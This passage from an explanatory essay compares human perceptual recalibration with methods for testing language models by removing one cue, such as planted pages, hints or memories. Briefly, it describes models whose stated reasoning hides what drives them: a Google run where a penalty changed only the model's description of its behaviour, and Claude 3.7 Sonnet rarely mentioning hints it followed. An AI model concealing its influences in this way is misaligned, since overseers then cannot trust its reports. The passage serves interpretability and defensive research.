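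Recalibrating hearing to match vision fixes the cause of the conflict if hearing has drifted. But if an experimenter has displaced the lights, recalibration reduces the conflict by making accurate hearing less accurate. Brains can therefore lose a warning sign without solving the problem, as the Google model did. However, the brain changes its estimate of where sounds are, while the penalty in Google's run acted directly on the model's description of what it was doing. Penalising a description is a particularly poor way to correct behaviour, because the description can change while the behaviour stays the same.

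### Running a model again without one cue

Brains are also difficult to study because these changes persist. An experimenter can't restore a person's brain after a mismatch and repeat the trial without one of the cues. *Repeatedly experiencing the McGurk effect induces long-lasting changes in auditory speech perception* found that repeated exposure to the illusion changed how people heard speech without video, and that the change lasted for months or years. The paper suggests that these changes may last because people learn separate mappings from sounds to syllables for different talkers. In contrast, people use one map of space for all sights and sounds, so ordinary experience could correct an error in that map more quickly.

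Researchers who study people have to average over many trials or compare different groups. Researchers who study neural networks can save a model's parameters and run the same model again with one cue missing, and the earlier run doesn't affect the later one. Haralambiev confirmed this repeatability by feeding a model's exact output back through it, which reproduced the original probe scores at every layer.

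Suppose a model gives "London" a probability of 0.90 when a planted page is in its prompt and 0.01 when it isn't. One measure of the page's influence is

log *P*("London" with the page) − log *P*("London" without it)

which is log(0.90 / 0.01), or about 4.5. Comparing probabilities avoids a problem with comparing single answers, which can differ because models usually choose their words partly at random. Researchers can also run the model with each document alone. If it gives confident but incompatible answers, the documents conflict, and nobody needed a probe to find out.

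Comparing a model's answers with and without a hint can reveal influences that the model doesn't mention. Researchers made this comparison in Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

Removing a cue from a prompt also shortens the prompt and moves the remaining text, which can change the activations for reasons unrelated to the cue. Replacing the cue with irrelevant text of the same length is a better control. Removing a memory is harder than removing a document, because a model's knowledge is spread through its parameters. Researchers may have to train a second version of the model without the relevant text, as Pham and colleagues did to study contradictory biographies.

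Comparing runs can show which source an answer depends on, but not which source is right. If removing a document changes the answer, the document may have introduced an error or corrected one in the model's memory. The method can also miss planted pages that support each other, because removing either page alone may leave the false answer unchanged. Trying every combination of five documents takes 32 runs. If researchers know which documents share an origin, they can remove each group together, which takes only one extra run per group.
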